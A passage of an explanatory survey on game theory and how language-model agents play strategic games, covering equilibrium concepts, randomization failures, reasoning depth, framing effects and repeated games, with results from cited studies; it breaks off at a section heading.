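# How language-model agents behave in adversarial games

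## Games, equilibrium and language-model players

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. Economists apply it to auctions and price competition, political scientists to arms races, and security researchers to the contest between attackers and defenders of computer systems. Researchers have recently also applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text from patterns learned in training. The researcher describes a game in words, the model answers with a move, and the researcher compares many such moves with what theory predicts. A model used this way is a language-model agent, meaning that it receives a description of a situation, chooses an action and may see the result before it chooses again.

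Interest in how language-model agents play games is partly practical. Foster notes in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) that people increasingly delegate strategic decisions to these agents, and that an opponent who learns one agent's habits may be able to exploit every other agent that runs on the same model.

### The parts of a game

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each player. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. In a game with a single simultaneous move, a player can use a pure strategy, such as "play heads", or a mixed strategy, which means choosing among the actions at random with fixed probabilities.

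A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff given what the others do, so it usually changes when their choices change. A dominant strategy is a best response to everything the others could do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, defines this formally in terms of expected payoffs. When everyone else plays their equilibrium strategies, a player's own equilibrium strategy must have an expected payoff at least as high as that of any alternative, including mixed (randomized) strategies. This definition allows ties, so a player may have other strategies that do equally well.

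In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss, so the payoffs in every outcome add up to zero. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who looks for the settings that disrupt a network most while a defender looks for the firewall settings that stop the disruption. A game whose payoffs always add up to some other fixed total works the same way.

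### Matching pennies

Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. If the coins match, Even wins 1 and Odd loses 1. If they differ, Odd wins 1 and Even loses 1. Even's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Even shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

No pair of fixed actions is stable. If both players show heads, Odd loses and would rather have shown tails. If Odd shows tails against Even's heads, Even loses and would rather have shown tails too. Odd would then prefer heads, and the cycle continues indefinitely.

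Suppose Odd shows heads with probability q. Even's expected payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If q is above 1/2, heads has the higher expected payoff, so Even should always show heads. But Odd should then always show tails, which contradicts the assumption that q is above 1/2. The same argument with heads and tails swapped rules out q below 1/2. So q must be 1/2, where Even's two actions have equal expected payoffs. The same calculation for Odd shows that Even must also show heads with probability 1/2. Each player then has an expected payoff of 0 and cannot raise it by changing strategy.

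Two features of this equilibrium confuse both people and models. First, once Odd mixes half and half, Even has no reason to randomize, since heads and tails give Even the same expected payoff. Even's mix matters only because Odd could exploit a lean towards either side. Second, each player's probabilities depend on the *other* player's payoffs. Suppose that Even's prize for matching on heads rises from 1 to 3 and Odd's payoffs don't change. In equilibrium Even still shows heads half the time, because Odd's incentives are the same, even though the larger prize seems to favor showing heads more often. Odd instead shows heads only one time in three (the q at which Even's expected payoffs from heads and tails, 3q − (1 − q) and 1 − 2q, are equal). The economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt built a laboratory game on this principle in 2001, and Foster later gave a version of it to language models.

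This kind of unpredictability is also useful outside the laboratory. Tax authorities audit at random to deter evasion, and Zhu mentions randomized patrols and firewall rules.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the usual story the police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each must either stay loyal to the other (cooperate) or betray them (defect). With the payoffs that many experiments use, the game looks like this, the row player's payoff first:

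| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields 5 if the other player cooperates and 1 if they defect, while cooperating yields 3 and 0. Defecting is better in both cases, so it is the dominant strategy. It is also better when a player is unsure what the other will do. If the other player cooperates with probability c, defecting yields 4c + 1 on average and cooperating yields 3c, an advantage of c + 1, which is at least 1. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

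Both players reason correctly but do badly because neither can bind the other to cooperate. Their payoffs add up to 6, 5 or 2 depending on the outcome, so the game is not zero-sum, and the players can gain together as well as at each other's expense. All this holds for a single round. When the same two players meet repeatedly, a defection can bring retaliation in later rounds, and cooperation can become worthwhile.

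### What equilibrium assumes, and how people fall short of it

Equilibrium rests on strong assumptions about the players. They must know the payoffs, which in Zhu's account of complete information means that everyone knows who is playing, what each player can do and what every outcome is worth to each of them. Their preferences must be consistent, and the payoffs must express those preferences. Someone who would feel bad about betraying a partner is not playing the game in the table above, even if the sums of money are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Finally, each player must have correct expectations about what the others will do. This last condition is necessary in matching pennies but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is best whatever the other player does.

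Human subjects often deviate from equilibrium. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, when one player's prize for matching on a particular action was eight times the base prize, 96 percent of subjects in that role chose the action, although the equilibrium rate is 50 percent. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) draws on human data from rock-paper-scissors, in which 36 of 90 players let the result of the last round influence their next move, and from a prisoner's dilemma experiment, in which people cooperated about 10 percent of the time in one-round games. Practice and higher stakes bring play somewhat closer to equilibrium. Professional tennis players and soccer penalty takers, whose sports require them to mix their choices, come closer to the equilibrium mix, according to studies that Foster cites.

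Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, attribute such departures to limited reasoning, noisy decisions and social preferences such as fairness. Two models from behavioural economics describe the limits on reasoning precisely, and researchers now fit both to language models.

Level-k reasoning is a model in which players think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without considering the other players. A level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on. The standard example is the beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player picks 33, a level-2 player 22 and a level-3 player 15. Repeating this reasoning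 indefinitely leads to 0, the equilibrium. People stop early, and their first guesses cluster near 37, as Teo recounts in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a working draft by an independent researcher.

In another game of this family, two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels, and whoever asks for exactly one shekel less than the other earns a bonus. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes a level-0 player as asking for 20, a level-1 player 19, a level-2 player 18, and so on down to the minimum of 11. The equilibrium is a mixed strategy, not the minimum request, which is why *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) pairs this game with the beauty contest to test a different kind of reasoning.

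Quantal response models assume that players calculate payoffs but sometimes choose a worse action. The more payoff a mistake would lose them, the less often they make it. In the formula that Jia and colleagues use, the probability of an action is exp(λU) divided by the sum of exp(λU) over all available actions, where U is the action's expected payoff and λ sets how closely choices follow payoffs. At λ = 0 the player picks at random, and as λ grows, the player settles on the best action. If a prisoner is certain the other will defect, and the payoff is 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, the formula gives defection a probability of 73 percent at λ = 1 and more than 99 percent at λ = 5. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player also correctly anticipates how often the other will err, and at λ = 1 each prisoner cooperates about 23 percent of the time.

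Jia and colleagues combine the two ideas in one statistical model. They argue that distance from Nash equilibrium alone is a poor measure of a language model because it reflects only the outcome, not how the model reached it. That seems right, but a reasoning level fitted to a model's choices has a similar weakness, because different processes can produce the same choices. Teo, who tested Qwen 2.5 models, argues that they retrieve a level suited to the type of game rather than work one out for the particular game. If so, calling such a model "level 2" describes its choices in the games tested but gives little indication of how it would play an unfamiliar type of game.

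### One trial, step by step

The typical agent in this literature is a plain model with a script as its prompt and no tools, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). This is simpler than the word "agent" can suggest. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, and published their full script in *Nicer Than Humans*. Newer models have replaced all three, but later experiments follow much the same procedure.

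The trial starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before anything else. Experimenters who give the model a persona (an identity, role or trait) usually put it here or at the top of the task description, often as a single sentence. Proverbio and colleagues completed the phrase "You are" with "cooperative" or "selfish", and neither agent learned the other's trait. Fontana and colleagues left personas out to see what the models did without them.

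Prompts also set out the rules and payoffs, and experimenters do this differently. The prompt in *Nicer Than Humans* names the two actions, gives each of the four payoff pairs in a sentence, specifies 100 rounds and sets the objective of collecting as many points as possible in the long run. Foster lists what every outcome earns but never tells the model to maximize its earnings. He also labels the actions with neutral letters and varies the letters and their order across 12 versions of each prompt, because models tend to favour particular letters and positions. Proverbio and colleagues express the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma as penalties, which the agent should keep low. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, name the equilibrium in their description of the prisoner's dilemma, though they found that removing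 this hint made little difference.

In a repeated game, the prompt also includes the history of play, because the model has no other record of earlier rounds. Fontana and colleagues supplied the moves and points from the last ten rounds, running totals and the current round number. The length of the history can change the result. Against an opponent who always defected, Llama 2 learned to defect and kept defecting when it was given ten rounds of history. When the prompt contained the whole history, it began to defect but gradually returned to cooperating, and it cooperated fully after round 50.

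The model now produces its answer, with or without written reasoning first. Foster tested some models both ways. In one condition the model returned a single letter, and in the other it reasoned step by step and ended with a fixed sentence stating its choice. Chance also affects the answer, because a language model samples each fragment of text from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different moves on different runs. A setting called temperature makes that distribution sharper or flatter.

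A program then extracts the action from the text. Fontana and colleagues asked for a small structured record with one field for the action and one for the reason. Formatting demands can distort the result. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked models to write out the probabilities of a mixed strategy in a strict format. Qwen3-32B gave a valid answer only 8 percent of the time, so the team did not treat its near-zero score as a measure of reasoning.

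In a repeated game, the program calculates the payoffs, adds the round to the history and prompts the model again. For any type of game, the experimenter then repeats the whole trial, because a single run of a random process is weak evidence. Fontana and colleagues played each 100-round game 100 times, and Proverbio and colleagues ran each configuration 10 times. Foster collected 480 answers per decision from the models he could run on his own machines and 120 from commercial ones. For a frequency of one half, the margins of error are about 4.5 and 9 percentage points, respectively.

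### Understanding the game, playing the equilibrium, playing well

Such trials can provide evidence on whether the model understands the game, plays the equilibrium, and plays well against its actual opponent. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

Researchers can test directly whether a model understands a game's rules and history. Fontana and colleagues asked their models questions during play, such as what the highest payoff in a round was, what player A did in round 5, and how many points B had. Accuracy on most questions was between 80 and 100 percent, although Llama 2 struggled with the totals until the prompt supplied them. A model that passes this quiz may still be unable to derive a strategy from the rules, and well-known games can hide this because textbooks print their solutions. Nie and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, answered named textbook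 games correctly but came close to equilibrium in only 34 percent of anonymous zero-sum games with two actions per player, and in 2 percent of those with five, even counting the best of four attempts. Familiar wording can also lead models away from the textbook solution. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found three larger models that always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when asked for an immediate answer. Cooperation fell to between 36 and 52 percent when the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" were replaced with "Circle" and "Square" and the payoff structure stayed the same.

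A model can also compute the equilibrium and then not play it. In a sample of replies that Foster read, every one from Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B computed the correct mix for his version of matching pennies and then gave an argument for one particular action. This is hard to fault in a single decision, because both actions have the same expected payoff against an opponent who mixes correctly. Over many decisions, however, the same prompt keeps producing the same action, so an observer can predict it. Equilibrium play therefore has to be judged by how often each action is played, but even these frequencies can mislead. A player who alternates between heads and tails plays each half the time and is perfectly predictable. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that their larger models alternated in roughly this way, and in some runs one player won every round while the measured distance from equilibrium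 was zero.

Playing well means finding a best response to the opponent at hand, and the equilibrium strategy may not be one. In a beauty contest where the average guess is 37, the winning number is about 25, and the player who has read the theory and picks 0 loses. (In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma the distinction disappears, because defection is best against everyone.)

The clearest case comes from Zheng and colleagues, who used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win with rock scores 4 points, a win with paper or scissors scores 3, and the two players' scores always add up to 4. The equilibrium is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each, and anyone who does so can expect to break even against any opponent. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, played against two simple programs that followed fixed rules. One program repeated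 its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats its last one. The models finished 14.6 points ahead of it on average, compared with only 6.3 for human players. The other program repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that its last one beats. Humans finished 24.7 points ahead of it, while the models finished 15.6 points behind. DeepSeek-R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, trailed by 52.7, and only Claude 3.7 came out ahead. Playing the equilibrium would have let the other five models break even on average against this program, but it would not have given them the lead that humans gained.

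## Single-round games: where choices match or miss the equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least a certain expected payoff, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. A player who departs from equilibrium can lose this guarantee. Exploitability measures the loss as the value of the game minus the strategy's lowest possible expected payoff, so it is zero for an equilibrium strategy.

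Matching pennies has a value of 0. Suppose Even, the player who wins when the coins match, shows heads 70 percent of the time. If Odd knows this, Odd always shows tails. Even then loses 1 point in 70 percent of rounds and wins 1 point in the other 30 percent, an average loss of 0.4 points a round. Even would gain 0.4 points a round against an Odd who always showed heads, but exploitability measures only the worst case. In that worst case, Even loses an average of 0.1 points a round by showing heads 55 percent of the time, and loses every round by always showing heads.

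### Failures of randomization

Many adversarial games have only mixed equilibria, so an agent that can't randomize is exploitable in them however well it reasons. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) began by testing whether models can randomize outside a game. In 100 separate calls for each value of p, they told the model to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise. At p = 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" twice, compared with the roughly 45 times expected from a model that followed the instruction.

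When p was below one half, the model almost never answered "1", and when p was above one half, it almost always did, so a graph of its answers against p looks like a step instead of a diagonal line. All eight models tested behaved this way. Raising Gemini's temperature from 1 to 2, the highest setting, made no real difference, presumably because the model had already settled on an answer before writing it down.

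Yang and Zhang also compared this habit with the models' preferences for particular words. When they asked Gemini to choose "sun" or "moon" with equal probability, it chose "sun" 98 percent of the time, but it never chose "sun" when they lowered that word's target to 49 percent.

Asking for several answers in one call brought the average closer to the target but made the sequence too regular. With a target of 15 percent and ten answers per call, a random process would produce exactly one "1" in about 35 percent of calls. Most of the models produced exactly one far more often, while Qwen 3 almost always produced none. When a sequence contains only one "1", an opponent who has already seen it can predict the remaining answers.

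In Yang and Zhang's asymmetric matching pennies, the model plays the matcher and wins or loses $1.50 if it shows heads, but only $1 if it shows tails. If it shows heads with probability p, its opponent expects to win 1.5p − (1 − p) dollars by showing tails and (1 − p) − 1.5p by showing heads. These are equal at p = 0.4, so the matcher should show heads 40 percent of the time. A matcher who always shows tails loses $1 a round to an opponent who knows it. Yang and Zhang report that the models could work out the correct mix but didn't play it. As the payoffs varied, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 again jumped from one pure strategy to the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 didn't switch abruptly, but their mixes were also wrong.

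The team then reworded the game as a business decision. A startup must position its product as luxury or affordable, while a dominant competitor that wants to drive it out of the market chooses between the same two options. If the two choices match, the startup gets nothing. If they differ, it gets $10 million for a luxury product or $15 million for an affordable one. The startup can guarantee itself $6 million on average by choosing luxury 60 percent of the time. If it makes a fixed choice, a competitor that predicts that choice can match it and leave the startup with nothing, so any fixed choice has an exploitability of $6 million.

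With this wording, the models looked for the game-theoretic solution much less often, and their choices became erratic. In the reply Yang and Zhang print, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the affordable product was the tempting choice, that the competitor would expect this and match it, and that luxury was therefore the better choice. But a competitor who reasoned the same way would choose luxury too. Each further step of this reasoning reverses the recommendation, and there is no reason within it to stop at any particular step.

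The prompts for the two games differ in more than their story, though Yang and Zhang call the games nearly identical. The business version describes the competitor's aim in words but gives no payoffs for the competitor, so the models may have been reacting partly to the missing payoffs. Changing only the names of the players and actions would be a cleaner test.

A model may fail to randomize because it doesn't realize it should, or because it can't choose at random. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) separated these causes with a game based on the Chinese story of Tian Ji's horse race. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round both players choose an unused horse, and the faster one earns a point. Picking at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy, because it makes every pairing of the two players' horses equally likely whatever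 order the opponent chooses. Before each move, a program drew one of the model's remaining horses at random and privately offered it to the model, so the model only had to decide whether to use it.

Five models played one another, with ten tournaments per pair. The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored the random horse under every prompt, and Doubao kept sending out its fastest horse early. The three stronger models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) used the random horse more when the prompt told them that random play was the equilibrium and they faced another strong model. This is weak evidence of strategic insight, since the prompt had supplied the answer. A prompt that told the old story and encouraged clever play sometimes led even the stronger models to follow fixed plans. Under that prompt, o4-mini first guessed that random play was the equilibrium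 but later doubted it. Models can therefore fail to decide to randomize, as well as fail to randomize properly once they have decided to. Ten tournaments are too few to say much about any single pair.

### Code tools and newer models

Silva (2024), in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, had Mistral v0.3, a small open model, play matching pennies 1,000 times. It chose heads 77.9 percent of the time. When Silva prompted it to play the mixed equilibrium, it chose heads 81.6 percent of the time, which raised its exploitability from 0.56 to 0.63 a round. Yet the model stated the equilibrium correctly when asked.

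Silva then told the model to make its choice in Python code first. It wrote a program that draws heads or tails with equal probability, which solves the standard game. It also solved standard rock-paper-scissors, but failed when Silva raised the payoff for paper beating rock from $1 to $2. The equilibrium is then to play scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter each. Code could make the random draw, but the model still had to work out the right probabilities, and it kept them equal. Its program would lose an average of 33 cents a round to an opponent who always plays paper.

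Newer models are better at calculating the mix. Yang and Zhang found that their models could derive a 40 percent mix. They also report, without publishing the data, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produce the right frequencies when users explicitly ask for code. An agent told to calculate a mix and then draw from it with code should therefore manage simple games. The business game suggests that, without such instructions, an agent would often fail to recognize that a situation calls for randomization.

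The gap between calculation and play still appears in Foster's 2026 results for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, though both are fairly small open models. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, cautions that recent work on frontier reasoning models complicates the earlier findings in important ways. The failures found in 2024 and 2025 are therefore a reason to test the largest current systems, but they don't show how those systems play.

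### How deeply models reason

Besides randomizing, an agent has to anticipate what the other player will do, and this ability also varies with the date of the model. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* notes that standard models from before the first reasoning models lacked this ability, while later standard models sometimes had it.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues tried to measure how deep this anticipation goes in 22 models in *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2025). Each model played each of 13 games 30 times. The team then estimated which mixture of shallow and deep players best explained the model's choices. In the statistical model, level-0 players pick at random. Players at higher levels respond to a mix of all the levels below their own, and they make fewer mistakes the higher their level. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, whose mean, τ, is the model's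 score. At τ = 1, about 37 percent of choices count as level 0, and at τ = 4.2 only 1.5 percent do.

GPT-o3-mini had the highest score in seven games, GPT-o1 in six and DeepSeek-R1 in five, counting ties. But no model led everywhere, as the scores in three of the basic games show:

| Model | Competitive | Cooperation | Mixed-motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| GPT-o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
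| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Granite 3.1 MoE (3B) | 1.10 | 3.40 | 3.90 |

Granite, a very small model, outscored all three leaders in the mixed-motive game, so size alone does not explain the ranking.

A low score can come from random choices, from deliberate mixing, or from consistently choosing a cautious action that no deeper-reasoning player would choose. DeepSeek-R1's score in the competitive game implies that about 93 percent of its choices were random, but it may reflect one of the other causes. The method could not measure depth of reasoning in ordinary matching pennies, because a level-0 player shows each side half the time. A level-1 player therefore has no reason to prefer either side, and the same holds at every higher level.

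GPT-o1's score of 0.14 in the mixed-motive game is ambiguous for a different reason. The team's example of this type is a prisoner's dilemma, in which any player who cares only about the payoffs and thinks even one step ahead will defect. A low score there may reflect a tendency to cooperate rather than shallow reasoning.

To learn how the three leading models made their choices, Jia and colleagues collected their reasoning texts, or summaries of them, and had researchers classify these without knowing which model wrote them. Two of the styles they found were maximin reasoning, which picks the action with the best worst-case outcome, and belief-based reasoning, which predicts the opponent's move and responds to it. These styles can lead to different choices in the same game. In one of the study's cooperation games, both players get 8 if they both cooperate and 5 if neither does. If only one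 cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 7. A maximin player refuses to cooperate, because refusing always yields at least 5. A belief-based player cooperates if it puts the chance that the other will cooperate above five in six.

The team found that a model's performance was closely tied to its dominant style and that longer chains of reasoning did not consistently improve it. The cooperation game suggests one reason. A maximin player chooses the same safe action however carefully it checks its arithmetic, because it does not consider how likely the other player is to cooperate. In the business game, further reasoning changed the answer, but only by switching it back and forth.

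An earlier version of the study tested whether asking models to reason step by step helps. With this prompt, Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 1.13 to 4.26 in the basic competitive game but fell from 4.23 to 0.56 in a coordination game with uncertain payoffs. Jia and colleagues concluded that the prompt mainly helps models that start with low scores. They suggest that stronger models may already reason this way without being told to, and that others get sidetracked. Each game was played only 30 times, so some of these changes could be noise.

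### Colonel Blotto and the limits of exploitability

Colonel Blotto is a zero-sum game in which two players divide their troops among several battlefields. Whoever has more troops on a battlefield wins it, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-70B a version with eight troops and three battlefields, which allows 45 allocations. They asked the model for a move many times and treated the frequencies of its choices as a mixed strategy.

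Twelve of the 13 allocations the model favored were easy to beat. Its two most common ones put every unit on a single field, which can at best draw. Yet the exploitability of its overall strategy was low, because the model spread its choices almost uniformly over all 45 allocations, so no counter-strategy could gain much against it. Kempinski and colleagues point out that this came from redundancy, not good choices. Low exploitability is therefore not enough to show that a model understands a game.

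The team then tried to improve the model's play with an outer program. In each round, the program gave the model a description of its opponent's likely play, prompted it for responses, simulated the results and kept the most successful responses. The simplest version responded only to the strategy from the previous round. In Colonel Blotto it cycled, with each new strategy beating the last but often losing to the one before that, and its exploitability was 1, the maximum. A second version responded to a mixture of the strategies from all earlier rounds and reduced exploitability to 0.22. A third found the equilibrium among the strategies collected so far, responded to that and reached 0.27.

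The three versions ranked differently in other games. In an all-pay auction, where everyone pays their bid and only the highest bidder gets the prize, the third version had an exploitability of 0.06 and the other two had more than 0.6. In a game where tennis coaches choose the order of their players, the second version had the lowest exploitability, at 0.09. In the prisoner's dilemma, all three reached zero exploitability after two rounds. Llama 2 is long outdated, but any agent that responds only to its opponent's last move can cycle when every strategy has another that beats it.

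### Concealing a secret

Some games also reward players for controlling what others learn. In the board game The Chameleon, everyone sees the same list of words, and everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows which word is the secret. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then the group votes on who the chameleon is. If the vote is correct, the chameleon can still win by guessing the secret word. The others therefore need clues that are specific enough to expose the chameleon but too vague to reveal the word.

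Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2026), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, calculated how well the two extremes of this trade-off can work. Suppose the clues barely depend on the secret. The chameleon can then imitate them, and a group of N players will find it hardly more often than by chance. With K words on the list and α as a limit on how much the distribution of clues may differ between any two words (measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence), the group's chance of winning against a well-prepared chameleon is at most

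1/N + ((N − 1)/N²) × √((K − 1)α/K).

For four players and 16 words, this is 25 percent at α = 0 and about 31 percent at α = 0.1. If the clues instead differ sharply from word to word, the chameleon can work out the secret, and the group's chance of winning shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows.

The group can also use the trivial strategy of giving the same clue whatever the secret is. The group then picks out the chameleon one time in four, and the chameleon guesses the secret wrong 15 times in 16, so the group wins about 23 percent of games.

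None of the six models came close to this. Each played 100 four-player games as the three informed players, with GPT-5 as the chameleon, and won between 0 and 6 percent. Most were good enough at finding the chameleon, but the clues were far too revealing. When GPT-5 played the informed players, it identified the chameleon in 64 percent of games, but the chameleon then guessed the secret every time, so the group won no games. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the chameleon in only 35 percent of games but had the best result, 6 percent, because the chameleon sometimes guessed wrong.

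The comparison is slightly unfair to the models. The trivial strategy works only if the informed players agree on it beforehand, and the models received no shared plan. GPT-5 was also the most successful chameleon tested, so a weaker one might have let the groups win more often. Still, a group can achieve 23 percent without thinking about the clues at all, and one might have expected three copies of the same model to do better than 6 percent.

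A later paper, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), looks inside Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss for the cause of their difficulties in games with hidden information. It describes two broken links, one between what the models observe and the beliefs about the game's hidden state encoded in their internal activations, and another between those beliefs and the models' actions. If this is right, better clues in the prompt may not be enough, because information can get lost at either link.

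### Framing

Framing is the story and wording around a game, as distinct from its payoffs. Yang's horse race and the business game both suggest that framing matters, although in theory it shouldn't. The earliest systematic test, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), combined four games with five settings: a summit of two heads of state, a meeting of chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a conversation between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends. Each setting also gave the model a role, so framing and persona overlap in this test. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each played each of the 20 combinations 300 times.

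The four games offer the same two actions, cooperate and defect, but have different payoffs. Defection is always the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma, while cooperation is always better in Prisoner's Delight. In Stag Hunt, players do best when they choose the same action. In Snowdrift, a player does best by choosing the opposite of the other player's action, and mutual defection is the worst outcome for both.

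GPT-4 always cooperated in Prisoner's Delight. In most settings it also tended to cooperate in Stag Hunt and to defect in Snowdrift and the prisoner's dilemma, so it treated the four games as only two kinds. When the game was set among friends, it cooperated every time, whatever the payoffs. It justified this by the value of a long-term relationship. But the prompt had ruled this out by stating that the players would meet only once and that the goal was to maximize their own benefit, according to a plain-language summary of the study (Heydari and Lore, 2024).

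GPT-3.5 mostly defected, even in Prisoner's Delight, where defection can only reduce a player's payoff. Lorè and Heydari measured how much each game and setting contributed to predicting a model's choices. For GPT-3.5, all five settings ranked above all the games, and they conclude that the model is highly sensitive to context. But its scores were all below 0.02, compared with up to 0.19 for GPT-4, so neither the setting nor the game explains much of what GPT-3.5 did. Llama 2 responded to both the game and the setting, and the friendship setting influenced it most.

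The researchers also limited replies to 50 tokens (word fragments) for the OpenAI models and 8 for Llama 2, which left very little room for reasoning. The exact pattern probably doesn't carry over to newer models, but sensitivity to wording persists in them. The three larger models that cooperated less when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced the word "Cooperate" with "Circle" were released well after GPT-4.

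### When leaving the equilibrium makes sense

Departing from equilibrium often wins more against a weak opponent, so judging models by their distance from it might seem unfair. If Odd habitually shows heads 70 percent of the time, Even can win an average of 0.4 a round by always showing heads, but would average zero with the equilibrium mix.

The horse races provide some evidence that models can exploit weaker opponents. A player who chooses horses at random is evenly matched against anyone, so the stronger models could beat the weaker ones by more than luck only by not randomizing. Yang found that they did use the random horse less against weak opponents and came closer to equilibrium against one another, as a good player would.

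Trying to exploit a weak opponent can't justify most of the other failures. Yang and Zhang's first task had no opponent to exploit. An allocation that leaves two of three battlefields empty can't beat any opponent, and defecting in Prisoner's Delight loses a player points against every opponent. In The Chameleon, the opponent was GPT-5, which was not weak. Departing from equilibrium also helps only if the departure is in the right direction, and most of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested lost ground to a very simple program.

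Some choices that depart from equilibrium are hard to judge on their own because they may be sensible given what the agent expects. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) therefore compares models' choices with theoretical predictions while controlling for their conjectures about how the others will play. A choice can then count as a best response even if it isn't part of an equilibrium. The conjecture itself may still be wrong, since an agent playing a single round against a stranger has little evidence for it.

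Acting on a mistaken conjecture about an opponent can lead to a large loss. Suppose Even believes that Odd shows heads 70 percent of the time but can't exclude that Odd knows Even's strategy. Always showing heads wins 0.4 on average in the first case and loses 1 in the second, so its expected payoff is positive only if the first case is more than 71 percent likely. A language model could realistically face an informed opponent, since anyone with access to the same model can send it the same prompt a hundred times and count the answers. An opponent has good reason to do this in a zero-sum contest between a network's attacker and defender, like the one that Proverbio and colleagues describe.

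## Repeated games: history, horizon and opponent

Players who meet more than once can react to each other's earlier moves, so a strategy in a repeated game has to specify a move for every possible history. One round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so there are 64 possible histories after three rounds. The best-known strategies cover all of these with a simple rule. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once, then always defects.

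Rules like these give even a selfish opponent a reason to cooperate, because defecting now loses them points later. How strong that reason is depends on the horizon, meaning the number of rounds and what the players know about that number.

### When retaliation sustains cooperation

The four payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma have standard letters. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the "sucker's payoff"). Each player gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. The usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

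Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another one, and that the opponent plays grim trigger. A player who always cooperates expects a total of

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets T once. The opponent then defects forever, so the best reply is to defect too, which yields P in every later round. The expected total is T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

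R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs, two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium if the probability of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Below 0.5, no threat can sustain uninterrupted mutual cooperation, because a player can always get at least P per round by defecting, and grim trigger already holds a defector to P. Above 0.5, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, since two players who always defect are in equilibrium at any δ. Cooperating with an opponent who ignores history always lowers a player's payoff. Milder retaliation requires a higher δ to sustain cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects once and then cooperates gets 5 and 0 in two rounds where cooperation would have earned 3 and 3. Cooperating is at least as good only if 3 + 3δ is at least 5, so δ must be at least 2/3.

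Multiplying all four payoffs by the same number does not change these thresholds. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that language-model agents may still react to the scaling.

### A known last round

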